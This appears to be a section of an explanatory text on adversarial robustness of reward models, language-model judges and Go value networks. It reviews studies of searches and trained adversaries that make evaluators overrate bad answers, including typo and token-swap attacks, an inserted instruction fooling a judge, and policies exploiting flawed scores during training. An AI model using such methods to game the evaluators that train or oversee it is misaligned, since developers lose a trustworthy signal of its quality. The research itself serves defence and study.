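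## Evidence from reward models, judges and game-playing networks

Most of the experiments behind these explanations used image classifiers, but evaluators of text, plans or game positions take different inputs and are subject to different searches. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255 but can't move a word 1/255 of the way towards another word, so the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Researchers who test evaluators of text therefore often require that an edit preserve the meaning instead of being small, and a person or another model has to judge whether it does. Checking every input is infeasible, as it was for images, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^511 texts of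 100 tokens.

A reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For pairs in which people preferred answer y₊ to answer y₋, training usually minimises the average of

−ln σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Scores of 2 and 0 imply an 88% chance that people prefer the first answer, and so do scores of 102 and 100. Because only the difference matters, most tests ask whether the model ranks a worse answer above a better one. A language model used as a judge does the same job by reading the answers and naming the better one, or by writing a grade.

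Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is another form of this search. Developers train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The policy can exploit errors in the score without access to the reward model's gradients.

### Rewording that should not matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on altered versions of RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt. It used 28 kinds of alteration that should preserve either the meaning or the ranking. Some added harmless text from a template, some introduced typo-like changes or paraphrased the text, and others applied only to code, mathematics or safety. Most changed both answers in the same way, so that any loss of style would affect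 both.

Every type of model lost accuracy, including three language models that read both answers and picked one. Some did worse than guessing. In the mathematics problems, the better solution always had its final answer in a box and the worse one always had it under a heading. Swapping these formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Of the seven models that output a score, the one that was most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

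Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer y with human rating s and a machine-written paraphrase ỹ, they minimised the average of

( r(x, y) − s )² + 10·( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )².

The loss therefore weights a difference between the two versions ten times as heavily as an equally large error in the rating. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

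| Prompts | Ordinary training, original text | Ordinary training, altered text | Paraphrase training, original text | Paraphrase training, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On harder chat, retraining reduced the accuracy lost to altered text from 16.6 points to 8.7, but slightly more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original text. On safety prompts, the retrained model was less accurate on both the original and altered text. It did improve elsewhere, including on alterations that look nothing like a paraphrase. Oddly, the drop that paraphrases caused on harder chat hardly changed, going from 6.6 points to 6.4.

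All these alterations came from a fixed list that was not tailored to any model's weaknesses. Wu and colleagues expected alterations aimed at a specific model to do more damage.

### Searching for edits that raise the score

A later experiment tested paraphrase training in that harder way. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied reward models and two kinds of search-engine model that score a passage's relevance to a query. For the reward models, it used 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three rejected ones. A search edited a rejected answer step by step, keeping the highest-scoring versions, until one outscored the good answer. The search could try 256 versions per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 in all.

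They used three kinds of edit: typos and shuffled words, token swaps found using the reward model's gradient, and more natural word swaps suggested by a separate language model. The table gives the percentage of rejected answers that reward models with 3 billion parameters ranked above the good one after the edits.

| Additional training | Typos | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
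| None | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| On paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 |
| On small changes to the token embeddings | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 |
| On a combination of attacks | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| On gradient-guided swaps, strongest setting | 30.3 | 42.0 | 89.7 |

Training on paraphrases helped on Wu and colleagues' fixed list but did almost nothing against a search. Training on attacks helped much more. When the search succeeded less often, it also needed more edits. Against the model trained on a combination of attacks, the search used an average of 276 typo-type edits instead of 98. But natural swaps still succeeded almost every time, and no training method completely stopped any of the three attacks.

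Training a reward model to withstand one kind of change did not guarantee robustness to another. When Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer, the ordinary reward model raised the answer's score in 2.3% of cases. Training on such insertions reduced that rate to 0.03%, while training on typos or token swaps made little difference.

These success rates depend heavily on how long the attacker searches. When the search was short, training one search-engine model on typos reduced successful attacks from 72% to 9%. With a longer search, the reduction was only from 99.7% to 78%, so the short search alone would have made the problem look nearly solved.

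The success criterion is also flawed because a rejected answer may no longer be worse than the good one after hundreds of edits. In one published example, natural swaps turned the end of a harmful answer into a garbled warning against the harmful request, so the answer may have deserved part of its higher score. The typo attacks are clearer evidence of overscoring because they produce mostly nonsense.

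Tamber and colleagues also attacked three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which had been trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as the researchers knew, on no attacks. Typos succeeded on 86% of answers for the model with 1 billion parameters, 57% for the one with 3 billion and 84% for the one with 8 billion. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model was about as robust to typos as the model of the same size trained on a combination of attacks, so a large amount of ordinary data may help. But the high success rate against the largest model shows that neither more data nor greater size reliably helps.

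They give only one example of an attack on a language-model judge. GPT-5.1, with reasoning set to high, rated a medical passage "perfectly relevant" to a query even though the passage began with an inserted violent instruction. They argue that the judge should have refused or given a lower grade, but this is debatable because the rest of the passage still addressed the query.

### Searching for whole answers

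The attacks so far edit existing text. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that generates new answers token by token. A language model trained to give good answers proposes likely continuations, and REFORM uses the reward model's scores to choose among them, favouring low scores. The result should be a good answer that the reward model underrates. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, REFORM uses a language model trained to prefer bad answers and favours high scores.

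They applied this method to 5% of the training pairs and retrained the reward model with the failures added, which increased one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. They then tested the new model on fixed changes such as padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words. Its rankings held up better than the original model's on average, but slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. In the version published a year later, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) reported an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%.

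On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Even before any attack, these reward models disagreed with the human label on about a third of ordinary pairs, although some of those labels may be wrong or reflect a close call. Pathmanathan and Huang did not rerun their search on the retrained model in their main experiments. They say finding every failure this way may be infeasible, and they don't claim general robustness.

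In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find answers that a reward model scores too highly. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards the policy for answers that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. A large disagreement between the two models suggests that the answer is unlike the training data and probably bad.

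In one simulation, a large reward model defined the true worth of each answer, and smaller models were trained to imitate it. An attack counted as a success only if the smaller model scored an answer above average while its true worth was far below that of ordinary answers. Adv-RM, whose policy was free to write anything, succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while a short search for synonym replacements never did. This shows how different the two notions of adversarial input are for text.

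They also attacked three of the best reward models on RewardBench, and asked people to compare the resulting answers with ones that the reward model had scored lower. People preferred the lower-scored answer in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases for the three models. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

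Bukharin and colleagues retrained the reward model after adding about 1,000 pairs, with the adversary's answer labelled as worse than an ordinary one. After two rounds, a new adversary trained in the same way no longer succeeded. They did not try a different kind of attack. Their attack looks for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it can miss an answer that fools both. RLHF provides a partial check, because its policy optimises only the ordinary score. With the retrained reward model, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual.

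### Go programs and their value networks

Go offers a cleaner test because the rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is good. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, uses a neural network with two main outputs. The policy head proposes moves, and the value head, which is the learned evaluator, estimates the probability of winning from the current position. KataGo uses both outputs to guide a tree search through possible continuations before it chooses a move.

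In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary through many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. This trick mainly exploited a failure of the policy head, and it worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. After the researchers blocked it with a simple rule, a new adversary learned to capture a large group of KataGo's stones arranged in a ring.

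An adversary trained to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it is not a strong player in general. Its strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts could learn to use it.

When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of games. The search relies on the value head to assess the positions where it stops, so the value head probably overrates positions in which the ring is in danger. If it rated them accurately, the search should usually avoid the danger in time. The policy head may contribute by giving low probability to the moves that would save the ring.

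KataGo's developers began adding positions from this attack to its training in December 2022, and the retrained network reliably beat the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against this defence and others. The table gives some of their results. KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level.

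| Defended network | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on positions from the attack, December 2023 | 512 | 91%, with a new strategy |
| The same network | 4,096 | 65%, with a ring |
| Also trained on positions from those two adversaries, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56%, with a ring |
| Trained in nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81%, with a ring |
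| The same network | 65,536 | 42%, with a ring |

In the nine-round experiment, each new network quickly learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time. But an adversary trained with less than 5% of the final network's training computation still won 81% of games against it. The rings differed only in details such as their size and the stones inside them. People find them all about equally easy to handle, but the networks did not generalise from one to the next.

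With these defences, the adversaries won less often than against the original KataGo, and attacking the final network took much more compute when that network searched more deeply. But Tseng and colleagues could not produce a network that withstood a new adversary trained against it, even in a game with clear rules and a limited choice of moves.

### Which explanations fit these failures?

| Failure | Possible explanation | Evidence |
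|---|---|---|
| The format of an answer changes its rank | A cue that predicts quality in ordinary data, like a non-robust feature | Wu and colleagues tested the reliance on format by swapping it, but not how the models acquired it |
| Bad answers unlike the training data score highly | Training leaves the score there undetermined | Bukharin and colleagues' simulation is a partial test |
| The same | Superposition or an oversized accepted region | Analogy from images |
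| Edits or rewording change the ranking | The score changes too steeply | Tamber and colleagues' embedding training is a weak test |
| The same | A tilted or dimpled boundary | Analogy from images |
| KataGo misjudges rings | Its convolutional design | Tseng and colleagues tested this and found evidence against it |
| The same | Too little variety in games against itself | Tseng and colleagues suggest this |

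Surface cues are the best-supported match. The format of a mathematical solution doesn't affect whether it is correct, yet swapping the formats changed the rankings. A plausible explanation is that the models learned from data in which format correlated with quality, but nobody has tested this by training two models on data that differed only in that correlation. Length is a similar cue, because people tend to prefer longer answers in many preference datasets. REFORM's padding test shows that extra words can disrupt a reward model's rankings and that retraining on failures reduces the damage.

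The case for undetermined scores rests on a simulation in which Bukharin and colleagues trained the target model and the second model on the same data, with different random seeds that affected its order. The adversary could reliably find answers that one model scored above average and the other scored very low. So the training data did not determine what those answers should score, which is what the off-manifold hypothesis would predict. This doesn't show that leftover weights were the cause, since any mechanism that depends on the details of a training run could produce such disagreements.

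Attacks on the three leading reward models transferred only weakly or not at all. This seems to be only weak evidence that the errors are accidents of individual models rather than patterns that all of them learn, because Adv-RM selects for errors that don't transfer. It searches for answers that a second model scores low, and for two of the three targets that second model was the third target. Nakkiran's images, which fooled one network but not ten others, were also made by a method that selects for such errors. Wang and colleagues' adversary had no such restriction, and its strategy did transfer to other Go programs.

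Two results count against a simple version of the linear explanation for text, in which edited answers outscore good ones mainly because of steepness. If that were so, limiting steepness should help. The closest equivalent of adversarial training on images is to train a language model on small changes to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens internally. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the attack success rate by no more than about four percentage points at the medium setting. Typos and natural swaps, which don't use the gradient, were also about as effective as gradient-guided swaps. These results don't refute the explanation, because replacing a token can move its embedding much further than the training did.

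Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks explain why Go programs lose to ring attacks. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make it hard to recognise that a long chain of stones forms a ring. They trained a program with a vision transformer, which does not have this limitation, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that a program playing only against itself learns a rule for judging whether a group is safe that works in nearly all of its own games. Training would do little to correct that rule until an opponent created a position where it fails.

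### Does an evaluator need to be free of adversarial inputs?

Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the Go work, argued in 2023 that AI systems would exploit flaws in the learned models used to train them. If they are right, a vulnerable evaluator is a problem even when no outsider attacks it, because the system being trained searches for the evaluator's flaws.

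The RLHF results give this view qualified support. Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies against reward models for three times the training length that gave the best results. People judged the resulting answers worse than lower-scored alternatives in only 18% to 24% of cases, compared with 79% to 100% for the adversary's answers. Many of the over-trained policies' answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. So optimising a flawed score degrades a policy, but at this scale it does not lead directly to the worst errors that a dedicated search can find. Longer training or a more capable policy might get closer to them.

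Tamber and colleagues found some benefit from making reward models more robust. Policies trained on the more robust models drifted less from the original language model, and a language-model judge preferred these policies' answers by 46% to 43% in one comparison, with the rest tied. That difference is small, and the judge is also a learned evaluator.

A common reply to Gleave and colleagues is that an evaluator needs to be right only about what the current policy produces, provided developers keep collecting new feedback. An error about answers the policy never produces does no harm. If the policy starts producing them, people will notice that they are bad, and the next round of training will correct the evaluator's scores.

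Bukharin and colleagues' retraining results fit this reply, since two rounds were enough to stop their adversary. The Go results are also compatible with it, because each network in the nine-round experiment learned to beat the adversary it had just faced, which is all that the reply requires. Each network then lost to the next adversary, and how much that matters depends on how much harm a policy can do before developers correct the evaluator. If developers collect new ratings every 100 updates and a policy needs 500 to learn to exploit an error, they will probably catch the problem early. If the policy needs only 20, it may spend the next 80 learning from a wrong score. Correction also comes too late if the evaluator has already approved a plan with irreversible consequences.

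The reply also depends on the quality of the new feedback. In Go, the result of each game provides it automatically, but with text somebody has to recognise that an answer is bad, and a language model can be worse at this than people. For one of the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked, people confirmed 83% of the adversary's successes, while one large language model judge confirmed only 24% and another 71%. Part of the gap may arise because the judges had to give the same verdict with the answers in either order. Still, developers who relied on the first judge for new labels could have missed most of these failures.

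Other critics object to the design itself, in which an agent considers many possible plans and carries out whichever one a grader scores highest. They argue that such an agent is drawn to every plan the grader overrates. They would rather use grades only to shape what the agent learns to do, so that it never has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes.

The evidence suggests that a limited search for high scores is often useful. Wu and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt with a language model and used a reward model to pick the best. As rated by a language-model judge, both the selected answers and those from a model trained on them beat the original model's answers in 60% to 80% of comparisons. KataGo also searches for moves that its value head rates highly, and the adversary's win rate fell from 97% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move to 72% when it searched 10 million.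 Go may be unusually favourable because the search follows the real rules and can check an estimate by playing further ahead, while a reward model's score for an essay or a business plan can't be checked this way.

Some evidence also supports the critics' distinction between learning from grades and searching for the highest one. The over-trained policies and the Adv-RM adversary all learned by reinforcement, but their answers differed greatly because they were rewarded for different things. The over-trained policies were not rewarded for writing answers that a second model would reject, and mostly did not write them. But they still drifted towards answers that the reward model overrated, so using grades only for training reduces the pressure on a flawed evaluator without removing it.
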